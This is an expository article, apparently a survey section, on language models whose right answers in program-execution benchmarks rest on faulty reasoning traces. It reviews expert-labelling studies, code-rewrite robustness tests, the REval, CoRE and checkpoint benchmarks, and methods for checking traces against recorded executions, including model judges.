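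Continuing the program from the faulty state narrows down the possible explanations for a right answer. In `largest_rise` with the first list, continuing from the wrong difference of 3 still gives 7, so the program's logic is enough to explain the right answer. In `sum_to`, continuing from 693 gives 5040, so an answer of 5050 needs another explanation, such as a second error, recall or a silent correction.

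### The share of right answers with faulty traces

*Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022) defines a *false positive rate* for mathematics problems, which is the number of right answers with faulty reasoning divided by the number of all right answers. For simulated programs, this share depends on three quantities:

- f, the share of traces that are faulty
- m, the probability that the answer is right when the trace is faulty
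- s, the probability that the answer is right when the trace is correct

The share of all cases with a faulty trace and a right answer is fm. The share with a correct trace and a right answer is (1 − f)s, where s is slightly below 1 because models sometimes misreport the output. Dividing the first by the sum of the two gives

share = fm / (fm + (1 − f)s)

Suppose 1,000 traces have f = 0.2, m = 0.3 and s = 0.98. Of the 200 faulty traces, 60 end in the right answer, and of the 800 correct traces, 784 do. Faulty traces therefore produce 60 of the 844 right answers, or 7.1%. If m is 0.5, the share rises to 100 of 884, or 11.3%. The next table shows other combinations, again with s = 0.98, and the inputs both here and in the table are illustrative values rather than measurements.

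| | m = 0.1 | m = 0.3 | m = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| f = 0.1 | 1.1% | 3.3% | 5.4% |
| f = 0.2 | 2.5% | 7.1% | 11.3% |
| f = 0.4 | 6.4% | 16.9% | 25.4% |

The value of m covers every mechanism, from discarded values to lucky guesses, so it depends heavily on the programs in the test. It would be high for functions that return True or False and low for programs in which every number affects the output. A higher m also raises outcome accuracy. In the example with 1,000 traces, accuracy increases from 84.4% to 88.4% when m goes from 0.3 to 0.5, even though the model produces just as many faulty traces.

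Outcome accuracy alone therefore cannot determine what share of right answers have faulty traces. With f = 0.4 and m = 0.64, the model produces twice as many faulty traces as in the first example and its accuracy is again 84.4%, but the share rises from 7.1% to 30.3%.

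## How often do right answers rest on faulty traces?

Orvalho and Kwiatkowska had experts judge the reasoning behind every right answer that nine models gave on a set of contest programs. The share they found flawed ranged from 0.2% for the two strongest models to 55.1% for Llama 3.2, a small model from Meta. Abdollahi and colleagues labelled only failures, so their results don't measure this share.

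The first version of the study, from May 2025, covered six models. A 2026 version added Qwen3-Coder, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3. The figures below come from the 2026 version unless another year is given.

### How the experts judged the replies

Each model received 479 programs from LiveCodeBench, each with one input. The model had to fill in the missing output and explain its prediction in at most 1,000 tokens. After a wrong answer, the model was told it was incorrect and could try again, for up to five rounds or five minutes. Mistral and SemCoder had only one attempt because they do not support a longer exchange.

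Experienced programmers then labelled the roughly 2,400 replies that led to right answers. Three of them labelled each reply independently, without knowing which model had written it, and they resolved their disagreements afterwards. The description of the labelling gives no agreement rate.

Orvalho and Kwiatkowska count the reasoning behind a right answer as *sound* if the model correctly describes the control flow and data flow that lead from the input to the output. They call any other right answer a guess based on flawed reasoning. Such guesses are close to coincidental correctness, but they are identified from an explanation the model gives on request, which may leave out most of the program states.

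The paper's examples of flawed reasoning are the `isAcronym` replies from CodeGemma and Mistral described earlier. Both models correctly answered False but gave invalid reasons. Mistral gave invalid reasons even though it had first rewritten the function correctly as a loop.

### The results for each model

The last three columns of the table divide each model's right answers by the quality of the reasoning.

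| Model | Right answers, % of programs | Flawed | Sound at first attempt | Sound after feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 38.6 | 55.1% | 25.9% | 18.9% |
| Mistral | 32.6 | 50.0% | 50.0% | – |
| CodeGemma | 33.2 | 44.7% | 51.6% | 3.8% |
| GraniteCode | 34.9 | 43.1% | 43.1% | 13.8% |
| SemCoder | 48.0 | 16.1% | 83.9% | – |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 62.6 | 10.3% | 81.7% | 8.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 50.5 | 3.0% | 95.4% | 1.6% |
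| GPT-5.2 | 97.5 | 0.2% | 91.2% | 8.6% |
| Gemini 3 | 100.0 | 0.2% | 99.8% | 0.0% |

The 0.2% rates for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 each represent a single program. Even if the 479 programs were a random sample of similar programs, GPT-5.2's one case in 467 right answers would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.2%.

Models can rank differently when only right answers reached through sound reasoning are counted. Llama 3.2 gave more right answers than GraniteCode, but it gave right answers with sound reasoning for only about 17% of the programs, compared with 20% for GraniteCode.

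The accuracy figures also include answers that a model gave only after feedback that its earlier ones were wrong. GPT-5.2 needed feedback for about 40 programs, so its first-attempt accuracy was about 89%. Extra attempts give a model more chances to guess, which makes Mistral's and SemCoder's shares of flawed answers hard to compare with those of the other models. The published figures do not show how many of the flawed answers came after feedback.

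If every wrong answer came with a faulty trace, the table implies that Llama 3.2, Mistral, CodeGemma and GraniteCode had faulty traces for 80% to 84% of the programs, SemCoder for 60% and Qwen2.5-Coder for 44%. Between 13% and 26% of each model's faulty traces would still have ended in the right answer. Much of the difference in the models' flawed shares therefore comes from how many faulty traces they produced, rather than from how often those traces ended in the right answer.

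Qwen3-Coder does not fit this pattern. It failed on about half of the programs, but only about 3% of its faulty traces would have ended in the right answer. Perhaps many of its failures had another cause, such as running out of time.

The paper's abstract puts the share of flawed reasoning at 10% to 50% for models trained on code. That range fits CodeGemma, GraniteCode, Mistral, SemCoder and Qwen2.5-Coder, but not Qwen3-Coder, which is also a code model and has a share of 3.0%. *From Brittle LLM Code Reasoning to MaxSAT-Based Verified Repairs* (Orvalho, 2026), a set of lecture slides, even lists GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 among the models fine-tuned for coding. The range describes small models from around 2024, and applying it to the strongest current ones would be a mistake.

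### What the experts accepted as sound

The low figures for the strongest models are only as reliable as the experts' labels, and the published examples suggest that the experts were sometimes lenient. The appendix gives four replies as examples of sound reasoning, but two of them, GraniteCode's second answer for `isAcronym` and Llama 3.2's list with the missing 3, contain the wrong steps discussed earlier.

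Another example comes from the slides for the study. The program `minPossibleSum` starts with a set containing only 1 and adds numbers while the set has fewer than `n` elements. For `n = 1` the loop never runs, so the function returns 1. Qwen2.5-Coder first simulated one pass and answered 3. After feedback it answered 1, with an explanation that Orvalho and Kwiatkowska presented in May 2025 as logically sound. But in that explanation, the loop "runs once" because 1 < 1 is false, which is a contradiction. In Orvalho's 2026 slides, the same explanation has "does not run" in place of "runs once".

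These examples suggest that a stricter comparison with the execution trace would find more faulty traces than the table shows, at least for the weaker models. They do not show how often the experts overlooked such slips.

Nye and colleagues' line-by-line scoring is one such standard. By their figures, about 9% of their best model's right answers had a faulty trace, compared with 73% for the version trained on less data. Those older models are not directly comparable with the nine here.

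The frequency also depends on which errors are counted. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), which includes questions on physics, examines 24 traces that reached the right answer despite an error.

| Where the error was | Traces |
|---|---|
| In an exploratory branch, or repaired before the conclusion | 8 |
| In a supplementary claim | 7 |
| In a calculation, without affecting the conclusion | 7 |
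| In the argument for the answer itself | 2 |

Counting every trace with an error would give 24 flawed traces, while counting only those without a valid argument for the answer would give 2. That study's annotators disagreed most often about exploratory reasoning, where a model tries an idea that it may later drop. In a simulated program, the equivalent would be a wrong value that the model corrects on the next line.

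The 1,000-token limit probably lowers the number of visible errors. A model can trace a short loop in full within the limit, but it has to summarise a long one, and a summary contains fewer values that could be wrong. For example, "The loop adds up the even numbers, which gives 2,550" may correctly describe the control and data flow, but the reader cannot see whether the model got every intermediate sum right.

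### Answers that come before the explanation

In several of the printed replies, the answer comes before the explanation. A language model produces text from beginning to end, so an explanation written after the answer cannot have helped produce that answer. The explanation may describe steps the model took internally, or it may be an after-the-fact justification.

In one example, GPT-5.2 had to give the output of `maxStrength`, a program that returns the largest product of any non-empty group of numbers from a list. For [−4, −5, −4], the right answer is 20, from −4 × −5. GPT-5.2 first answered 80, but in the explanation that followed, it multiplied all three numbers and correctly got −80, contradicting its answer. After feedback, it answered 20 and gave a correct explanation, again with the answer first.

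Whether a model gives its answer before or after its explanation may also affect its flawed share. In the printed examples, the four models with the highest shares, Llama 3.2, Mistral, CodeGemma and GraniteCode, all answer first. SemCoder and Qwen2.5-Coder work through the program first, and their shares are much lower. One or two replies per model are too few to establish a pattern, but an effect is plausible because a model that answers first cannot use its written steps to find the answer and may then have to justify a guess.

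For the weaker models, the experts may thus have found many flawed explanations rather than flawed calculations. They did not judge any reasoning that GPT-5.2 did before its visible reply. Asking all nine models to write the steps before the answer would make the comparison fairer.

Prior exposure to the programs is a further problem. The three models that may have had LiveCodeBench in their training data also have the lowest flawed shares. A model that has memorized a problem can reproduce both the answer and a description of what the program does, which makes a sound explanation easy to write. Qwen2.5-Coder could have been trained on the benchmark too. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska write that it and the five remaining models came out before LiveCodeBench, but the benchmark dates from March 2024 and Qwen2.5-Coder's technical report from September 2024. Exposure does not guarantee success, since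 Qwen3-Coder still failed on half of the programs.

### Testing the same programs in a different form

Orvalho and Kwiatkowska also tested whether models still get the right answer when someone rewrites the program without changing what it does. A small rewrite should make little difference to a model that follows the execution, but a model that relies on having seen the program before may fail.

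They used five rewritings, which the example program `largest_rise` can illustrate. *Renaming* replaces a variable's name with random letters, for instance `best` with `uoWIfiQc`. *Mirroring* turns a comparison around, so that `d > best` becomes `best < d`. *Swapping branches* negates the condition of an `if` statement and exchanges its two branches, which is impossible in `largest_rise` because it has no `else` branch. *Loop conversion* replaces a `for` loop with an equivalent `while` loop. *Unrolling* moves the last pass out of the loop, as in this version:

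```
def largest_rise(xs):
    best = 0
    i = 1
    while i < len(xs) - 1:
        d = xs[i] - xs[i-1]
        if d > best:
            best = d
        i += 1
    if i < len(xs):
        d = xs[i] - xs[i-1]
        if d > best:
            best = d
        i += 1
    return best
```

The program still computes the same differences in the same order. For [3, 10, 4, 9, 8], the loop makes three passes and the code after it handles the fourth difference.

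For each type of rewriting, the researchers produced at most two new versions of each program and checked that they still passed the tests. The table shows the 2026 LiveCodeBench results for three of the nine models. Orvalho also reports these results.

| Version of the program | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 | SemCoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.1% | 100.0% | 48.0% |
| Renamed variables | 98.5% | 68.1% | 62.4% |
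| Mirrored comparisons | 81.0% | 76.0% | 48.9% |
| Swapped branches | 78.3% | 71.4% | 40.3% |
| `for` converted to `while` | 72.4% | 55.3% | 40.1% |
| Unrolled loop | 29.0% | 29.6% | 15.2% |

(GPT-5.2's accuracy on the original programs is 97.1% here and 97.5% in the table of expert labels.)

The largest drop is 70.4 percentage points, for Gemini 3 on unrolled loops. The paper concludes from such drops that even the strongest models are fragile and rely on the surface form of the code.

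### Does unrolling really cause a 70-point drop?

The drop for unrolled loops may come mostly from how the researchers calculated the percentages. Many programs have no loop that the tool can unroll, so they have no unrolled version. If the percentages are still out of all 479 programs, a model that solves every unrolled program will score far below 100%.

The scores of the two strongest models fit this explanation. By these percentages, GPT-5.2 solved 139 programs with unrolled loops and Gemini 3 solved 142, although the two models are 30 points apart on programs with renamed variables. The small gap for unrolling would make sense if only about 30% of the programs had an unrolled version and both models solved almost all of them.

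The first version of the study provides stronger evidence. In Orvalho and Kwiatkowska's 2025 results, unrolling had only a small effect on the same small models.

| Model | Original, 2025 | Unrolled, 2025 | Unrolled, 2026 | 2026 score as a share of 2025 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGemma | 38.6% | 32% | 10.9% | 34% |
| GraniteCode | 34.0% | 27% | 8.4% | 31% |
| Llama 3.2 | 41.1% | 33% | 9.4% | 28% |
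| Mistral | 32.0% | 33% | 10.4% | 32% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 62.0% | 60% | 18.4% | 31% |
| SemCoder | 48.0% | 48% | 15.2% | 32% |

SemCoder's accuracy on the original programs was the same in both versions, but its accuracy on unrolled loops fell from 48% to 15.2%. For all six models, the 2026 score on unrolled loops is roughly 30% of the 2025 score. This would happen if the researchers divided by the number of unrolled programs in 2025 and by the size of the whole benchmark in 2026, with about 30% of the programs eligible for unrolling. On CRUXEval, the six models' 2026 unrolling scores are likewise 26% to 29% of their 2025 scores, and GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 score 23.0% and 24.4%.

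The published tables do not list how many programs were eligible for each rewriting, so this remains an inference. The researchers could also have changed the unrolling procedure between the two versions, but a harder procedure would probably not have lowered every model's score by the same proportion. If about 30% of the programs were eligible, GPT-5.2 solved nearly all of the unrolled ones, and its reported 68-point drop largely disappears.

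The 2025 results also make it more likely that renaming appeared to help because the model got extra attempts. SemCoder scored 49% on renamed programs in 2025, and the 2026 score of 62.4% may count a program as solved if the model got either of its two renamed versions right.

Some of Gemini 3's drops remain even if the percentages refer to the whole benchmark. GPT-5.2 solved renamed versions of 98.5% of the programs, so at least 98.5% had a renamed version. Gemini 3 solved all of the originals but only 68.1% of the programs when renamed, which is at most 69% of those eligible. By the same reasoning, it solved at most 76% of the eligible programs with converted loops, 91% with swapped branches, and 94% with mirrored comparisons. GPT-5.2's scores do not establish a drop for any of the rewritings, because it may have solved nearly all of the eligible programs.

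Gemini 3 gave a sound explanation for 99.8% of the original programs. If those explanations describe how the model found its answers, they are hard to reconcile with its result for renamed variables. The model may have recognised many of the originals and written correct explanations for answers it already knew. Failures on the renamed programs could also have other causes, such as timeouts. Either way, the failures do not show that the original explanations contained mistakes. Orvalho gives one example in which both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 fail, a version of `minPossibleSum` that only renames the set to `eAJMfVcq`.

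The rewritings can also turn a wrong answer into a right one. In the 2025 results of Orvalho and Kwiatkowska, SemCoder solved 48.0% of the original LiveCodeBench programs but 84.6% in at least one version. Some forms of the code may have been easier for the model, but five rewritings with up to two versions of each also gave it as many as ten extra attempts per program, and some of those would succeed by chance. Running the original program the same number of times would show how much of the gain comes from the rewriting.

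### Rates in mathematics

Researchers have measured the same problem in mathematics for longer. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) defines a *trace error rate*, the share of problems with a correct final answer for which the model wrote at least one incorrect step. It reports this rate separately because wrong steps behind a right answer are harder to filter out automatically than wrong answers. In *Step-KTO* (2025), 27.3% of a small model's right answers on a set of competition problems contained a wrong step before additional training, although another language model judged the steps. In *Right Is Not Enough* (2025), which used harder olympiad questions, human checkers found sound reasoning behind only 58 of 117 right answers. In *Large Language Models and Mathematical Reasoning Failures* (2025), four of eight models got the right answer to one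 problem, but none of them justified it correctly. *Brains vs. Bytes* (2025) attributes many such answers to trial and error or to generalising from a few cases. These rates are much higher than the 0.2% for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, but the models are older and the standard is different. An olympiad solution has to prove that the answer holds in general, while a simulated trace only has to get the steps right for one input.

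## How can a trace be checked against the real execution?

Experts who read a trace can overlook a wrong value when the final answer is right. For programs, software can do much of the checking. Researchers add instructions that record the program's states as it runs, which gives them a record of the correct steps. They then match each statement in the model's trace to a point in this record, find where the two first differ, and score the values, execution path and output separately.

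### Recording the execution

Adding recording instructions to a program is called *instrumentation*. One way to record a run is to use a tracer, a tool that notes each line as it runs, along with the values of the variables. *CoRE* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well models predict what happens during a run, uses Python's execution tracing. The other is to insert print statements into the program. In *StepCodeReasoner* (2026), a language model inserts an average of three to five per program. Each new line pushes the lines below it down, so the researchers have to map the old line numbers to the new ones.

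The recorder has to copy lists at every step. If it stores only a reference to a list and the program later changes that list, the earlier entries in the record change too. Instrumentation must also not change the program's behaviour. Chen and colleagues checked that their instrumented programs still produced the normal output. They excluded two programs whose output varied between runs, because a single recording cannot serve as the standard for such programs.

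### Matching the text to the record

Suppose a model simulates `largest_rise` on [3, 10, 4, 9, 8] and writes: "best starts at 0. 10 − 3 = 7, so best becomes 7. Then 4 − 10 = 6, which is not more than 7. 9 − 4 = 5, no change. The last element changes nothing either, so the answer is 7."

The execution trace has sixteen visits to lines. The table leaves out the five visits to the `for` line, which the text never mentions.

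| Visit | Real execution | Model's text | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `best = 0` | best starts at 0 | match |
| 3 | `d = 7` | 10 − 3 = 7 | match |
| 4–5 | condition true, `best = 7` | best becomes 7 | match |
| 7 | `d = −6` | 4 − 10 = 6 | first divergence |
| 8 | condition false | not more than 7 | match |
| 10 | `d = 5` | 9 − 4 = 5 | match |
| 11 | condition false | no change | match |
| 13 | `d = −1` | – | not stated |
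| 14 | condition false | changes nothing | match |
| 16 | returns 7 | the answer is 7 | match |

The output and all four decisions at the `if` line are correct. The score for values depends on which values are counted. The model stated five values of `best` and `d`, and four of them are right (80%). But the program assigned six values to these variables, so the model reported only 67% of them correctly. A model can improve the first score by leaving out values it might get wrong, but the second score penalises it for being brief.

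Researchers can also score the path in several ways. DexBench (Hasanov et al.) compares the set of lines that ran, ignoring their order and how many times each one ran.

One wrong value can cause many later mismatches with the real execution, as Gemini's 9 in place of 8 did in HumanEval-130. If each step is instead checked against the model's own previous values, only the 9 is wrong, because 3 + 9 + 1 + 3 is 16. *VeryTrace* (2026) automates this kind of check for written reasoning in general. It translates the text into a series of typed steps and recalculates each computation from the state the model had reached. The comparison with the real execution is still needed, because a trace that starts from a misread input can be consistent with itself from beginning to end.

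Traces in free wording are hard to match to the real execution. A model may call `best` "the maximum so far", or write `d = 5` without identifying the pass of the loop. "After element 3" could refer to the third element or to `xs[3]`, which is the fourth. A value may be right before a line executes and wrong after it. If the model writes "6, no, −6", the checker needs a rule for corrected mistakes. *ExComm* (2026), which uses a language model to find errors in the work of other models, records both the error and whether a later step recovers from it.

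A fixed format removes most of this ambiguity. For example, the code world model in *Debugging code world models* writes two dots for any variable that has not changed. A checker can replace the dots with the value from the previous state and compare the result directly with the real execution.

*CodeAlchemy* (2026) checks whole traces by exact match. In its test, TraceEval, a model must write the trace text that each of 1,050 programs in 14 languages would produce. Traces can have up to 300 lines, and one wrong line makes the match fail. Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched the real trace in 5.6% of cases. The figure is low partly because the researchers selected the 75 programs per language on which two smaller models did worst.

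### Shortcuts and omissions

A trace can leave out steps without being wrong. If a model finds `sum_to(100)` with the formula n(n + 1)/2, a line-by-line comparison would count all 100 loop passes as missing, although the formula is valid.

A checker can treat a skipped stretch as a single large step and compare the recorded state at the point where the trace resumes with the state given in the trace. A shortcut is legitimate if the text gives a valid rule for the skipped steps and every variable that matters later has the right value when the trace resumes. It is an omission if a skipped statement changed a value and the trace continues with the old one, as when a trace leaves out `best = d` in the first pass of `largest_rise` and continues with `best = 0`.

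Software can check the values at the end of the stretch, but it usually cannot tell whether the model had a good reason for them. "After the loop, best is 7" passes this check whether the model worked out the 7 or guessed it. Deciding whether a shortcut is justified therefore requires a reader or a formal proof that the rule holds.

### REval's four questions

Researchers can avoid the matching problem by asking the model about particular moments instead of reading its trace. Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning Runtime Behavior of a Program with LLM*, introduced a test of this kind called REval, which they presented at the International Conference on Software Engineering in 2025. (Junkai Chen is the first author of this paper, and Xiaohong Chen is the first author of the checkpoint benchmark.)

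REval uses programs from HumanEval and from ClassEval, a collection of programs organised as classes. A tracer records the executed lines and local variables, and the test has four questions based on this record. The table gives the questions and correct answers for the line `best = d` in `largest_rise`, again with the list [3, 10, 4, 9, 8].

| Question | Example | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Does the program execute `best = d`? | Yes |
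| State | What are the value and type of `best` after that line? | 7, a whole number |
| Path | Which line runs next? | The `for` line |
| Output | What does the function return? | 7 |

Junkai Chen and colleagues assume that each question requires the knowledge needed for the one before it, so a model that gets one question wrong should also get the later ones wrong. Their *incremental consistency* score gives 1 point if all four answers are right, ½ if only the answer about the output is wrong, ¼ if only the first two are right, and ⅛ if only the first is right. Any other pattern scores 0. The final score is the average of these points multiplied by 100.

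| Problem | Coverage | State | Path | Output | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | right | right | right | 1 |
| B | right | right | right | wrong | ½ |
| C | right | wrong | wrong | wrong | ⅛ |
| D | right | wrong | right | right | 0 |

The consistency score for these four problems is 100 × (1 + 0.5 + 0.125 + 0)/4, or about 40.6, although the model answered 11 of the 16 questions correctly (69%). Problem D scores 0 even though the model answered three of its questions correctly.

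The assumed order does not always hold. In `largest_rise`, the `for` line follows `best = d` whatever value `best` has. A model can therefore get the state wrong and the path right without contradicting itself, but the score still counts this as inconsistent.

The models in the 2024 study are now several generations old. GPT-4-Turbo did best, scoring 88.4% on coverage, 71.4% on state, 57.7% on path and 82.6% on output. Its consistency score was 42.5, about twice that of GPT-3.5-Turbo (20.6). The average across fifteen models was 61.8% on output but 35.6% on state and 19.4% on path, with a consistency score of 10.3.

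These models answered without writing out steps. When CodeLlama-7B-Instruct wrote out its steps, its path accuracy rose from 10.8% to 21.4% and its consistency score rose from 4.1 to 7.5. However, its output accuracy fell from 62.6% to 55.8%.

A low consistency score may just reflect low accuracy. If GPT-4-Turbo's four answers were statistically independent, its accuracy on each question would give a consistency score of about 35. The measured score was 42.5, so right answers tended to occur together. Across all the models, consistency and average accuracy had a correlation of 0.94, so the score adds little to a ranking by accuracy.

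### The effect of the prompt on state questions

CoRE also compares outputs with intermediate states, using newer models. It has 60 programming problems with 255 implementations, and 243 questions about values during the run. Language models wrote the questions from recorded traces, and human experts checked them.

Gao and colleagues count a model's output predictions for a problem as correct only if it gets every output right for every implementation. By this measure, GPT-5 scored 84.6% when the prompt asked for a direct answer, but it answered only 19.0% of the questions about the program's state correctly. They call this "superficial execution" and conclude that models often invent intermediate states while getting the output right.

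The state scores depended heavily on the prompt, though. When it asked for step-by-step reasoning, GPT-5's state score rose to 64.9% and o3's rose from 9.7% to 67.6%, while their output scores changed by only a few points. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 68.0% on the state questions with the direct prompt. It seems unlikely that GPT-5 could simulate the programs well enough to predict their outputs but was that much worse than DeepSeek at predicting their states. The direct prompt may have led GPT-5 to reason less about the state questions or to answer them in a format the grading did not accept.

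With step-by-step prompts, seven of the eight models had state scores between 63% and 68%, although their output scores ranged from 34% to 88%. Perhaps the same third of the questions is hard for all of them. Some questions could also be ambiguous or have wrong reference answers, which would limit every model's score similarly. The published totals are not detailed enough to distinguish between these explanations.

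### The checkpoint benchmark

The benchmark by Xiaohong Chen and colleagues requires a model to give several values at once, at an exact point in a long execution. Most of its 400 cases use hard LiveCodeBench problems, 283 in Python and 35 in C++. The rest are 30 textbook algorithms, 22 programs from another contest collection, and 30 inputs for one routine from NetworkX, a Python library for working with networks.

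Each case has four tasks. In two, the model predicts final outputs, and in the other two it predicts the values of variables at a checkpoint. Both checkpoint tasks use the longer input and the same set of variables, with one checkpoint inside a loop and the other just after it. The researchers required each checkpoint to be reachable, its values to be the same on every run, and at least one variable to change between the two checkpoints.

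| Setting | Output, shorter run | Output, longer run | State inside loop | State after loop | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high | 93.0% | 77.0% | 65.5% | 63.5% | 74.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, high | 91.5% | 71.0% | 52.8% | 39.8% | 63.8% |
| GLM-5.3, high | 87.2% | 64.5% | 36.2% | 33.2% | 55.3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, high | 82.0% | 44.2% | 16.5% | 14.5% | 39.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, minimum | 46.2% | 32.9% | 7.8% | 12.6% | 25.2% |
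| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, off | 19.2% | 14.5% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 8.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, off | 12.2% | 13.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 6.3% |

"High", "minimum" and "off" refer to the reasoning setting. All percentages are shares of completed responses, and 49 of the 11,200 requests returned nothing.

The NetworkX routine lowers every model's score. GPT-5.6 Sol with high reasoning solved 6 of the routine's 120 tasks, none of them state tasks, and no other setting solved any. Without the routine's 30 cases, GPT-5.6 Sol's state scores would be 70.8% inside the loop and 68.6% after it.

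In one case, `abc310_e`, the program goes through a string of zeros and ones. The variables `cnt0`, `cnt1` and `ans` start at 0. On each pass, the program calculates `dp0` and `dp1` by a rule that depends on the current character:

| Character | `dp0` | `dp1` |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | `cnt0 + cnt1` |
| 1 | `cnt1` | `cnt0 + 1` |

It then adds `dp1` to `ans` and copies `dp0` and `dp1` into `cnt0` and `cnt1` for the next pass. After the last pass, it prints `ans`.

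For the short input `00110`, `dp1` takes the values 0, 1, 2, 2 and 4, so the program prints 9. The long input is `01` repeated 501 times, which makes 1,002 passes through the loop. The four right answers are:

| Task | Right answer |
|---|---|
| Output, shorter run | 9 |
| Output, longer run | 251502 |
| State inside the loop, before pass 502 | `ans = 63250`, `cnt1 = 500`, `dp1 = 500` |
| State after the loop | `ans = 251502`, `cnt1 = 2`, `dp1 = 2` |

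The checkpoint inside the loop is at the start of pass 502, after 501 completed passes. If a model also simulates pass 502 before reporting the state, it gets `ans = 63252`, `cnt1 = 2` and `dp1 = 2`. All three values are wrong for the checkpoint, even though the model simulated every pass correctly.

The long input also allows a legitimate shortcut. `dp1` is always 2 on the even-numbered passes, and it goes 0, 2, 4 and so on up to 1,000 on the odd-numbered ones. The total is therefore 501 × 2 + 500 × 501, which is 251,502. A model that uses this pattern can give the right output without writing out 1,002 passes.

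A model can make mistakes even when applying a valid rule. Xiaohong Chen and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol a checked rule of this kind for each of 12 difficult programs, with three attempts per program. It got 26 of 36 outputs right, compared with 24 without the rules. When also asked for a visible explanation, it got 24 right with or without the rules. In some answers, the model stated the rule correctly but then made an arithmetic mistake or miscopied a value.

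### Right outputs alongside wrong states

GPT-5.6 Sol's scores might suggest that many of its right outputs came from faulty traces. Testing this directly would require knowing, for each case, whether the model got both the output and the state right. The paper reports paired results only for the shorter and longer runs. Among 2,397 pairs of Python answers from all seven settings, 528 were right on the shorter run and wrong on the longer one, and 147 were the reverse. For the four settings with high reasoning, the numbers were 339 and 26.

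No table combines outputs with states, but the totals limit how much they can overlap. On the 400 longer runs, GPT-5.6 Sol got 308 outputs right and 254 of the states after the loop. At least 54 of the right outputs (308 − 254) must therefore have come with a wrong state answer, and at most 146 could have, because it gave only 146 wrong state answers. That is between 18% and 47% of its right outputs on these runs.

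This range does not estimate coincidental correctness, because the model answered each question in a separate session and could have simulated the program correctly in one session but made an error in another. The researchers kept one answer per task, so the results do not show how often the model would change its answer if asked again.

The state tasks are also harder because they use instrumented code with an extra counter and require the model to find the exact checkpoint and give a structured answer with several values. In `abc310_e`, the state after the loop includes the output, 251,502, and two other values, `cnt1` and `dp1`. A model that used the shortcut to find the output would still have to work out the other two, and one wrong value makes the whole answer wrong.

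Formatting probably explains little of the gap for GPT-5.6 Sol, since only 18 of its 1,600 responses broke the required outer format. It may matter more for Qwen3.8-27B, which broke the format 429 times with high reasoning, although the grader accepted a correct answer in the wrong format if it could extract it.

A more direct test would be to request both the output and the state for the same code in a single response, and to repeat each request several times. If the model still gave a wrong state with the right output, that would be evidence of a faulty trace, unless the model had used a shortcut that did not depend on the state.

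### Annotators, automatic checks and model judges

Many studies use a language model as a judge, giving it the trace and asking whether the reasoning is correct. The table compares this method with the other two.

| Method | Cost | Coverage | Known errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | High, often several people per trace | Any wording, including shortcuts and reasons for errors | Overlook wrong values behind right answers; disagree about categories |
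| Automatic state checks | Low once the program is instrumented | Values and decisions stated in a checkable form | Match a statement to the wrong moment; cannot assess unstated reasons |
| Model judges | Low per trace | Any wording, for very large numbers of traces | Miss contradictions; raise false alarms; share errors with other judges |

Human annotation is slow. Abdollahi and colleagues needed six people to label their failed traces and review the labels. Modern traces can also be too long to read in full. In *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* (2026), a study of how models translate problems into formal programs, 2,000 responses contained about 372,000 paragraphs. The researchers had model judges label the paragraphs and checked the judges on small samples, often of 20 items.

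Automatic checks can also be wrong if they are set up incorrectly. Xiaohong Chen and colleagues found incorrect checkpoints in seven of their cases and had to collect 69 predictions again.

Two studies from 2025 and 2026 found that model judges agree with people fairly often, but neither tested the judges on simulated program traces. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026), a model judge and human annotators agreed on 89.3% of 664 judgements about whether a response met a criterion, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.76. They agreed less often (80.7%) about which step the criterion applied to, which is closer to the task of finding the first step where a trace diverges from the real execution. In *Reasoning Trajectories for Socratic Debugging of Student Code* (2025), where the traces explain mistakes in student programs, a model judge agreed with an expert on 76.7% of 30 traces.

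Judges sometimes accept faulty reasoning and sometimes report errors that aren't there. *Does Accuracy Equal Evidence?* (2026) describes a trace that placed 18.13 in the wrong range, even though it is below the boundary of 18.5. The judge, a Claude model, accepted the reasoning, but the human auditor caught the contradiction. In *Solver to System* (2026), a judge and an expert checked 20 explanations for false claims about scientific simulation code. They disagreed on two, and both times the judge reported a false claim that the expert did not.

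A particular risk in detecting coincidental correctness is that the judge will ignore faulty steps and look only at whether the final result is correct, a tendency that *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) lists as "fallacy oversight". *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) adds that judging a whole chain usually takes more ability than judging its answer, because the judge has to verify every step.

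False alarms matter most when faulty traces are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 right answers have a faulty trace, and a judge catches 9 of them but also flags 5% of the correct traces. It will flag about 59 traces, of which 9 are faulty. A researcher who relied on the judge would estimate that 5.9% of right answers have a faulty trace, when the true rate is 1%. So a judge that is good enough for small models with many faulty traces could be useless for measuring the rate in the strongest models.

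Adding judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Three judges that are each right 90% of the time would reach the right majority verdict in 97.2% of cases if their errors were independent, but in only 90% if they always made the same mistakes. In the experiments in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), the judges' errors were not independent, and majority voting did not reliably improve the results.

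Letting a judge run code is more promising. According to *LLM-as-a-Judge for Software Engineering* (2025), a review, a code-execution tool raised one judge's agreement with the correct verdicts from below 42% to about 72%. That judge was assessing programs, but a judge of simulated traces could use the recorded execution in the same way. Similarly, the judge in *LinAlg-Bench* (2026) looks for the first wrong value in a matrix calculation, and the researchers check its output against answers computed by mathematical software.

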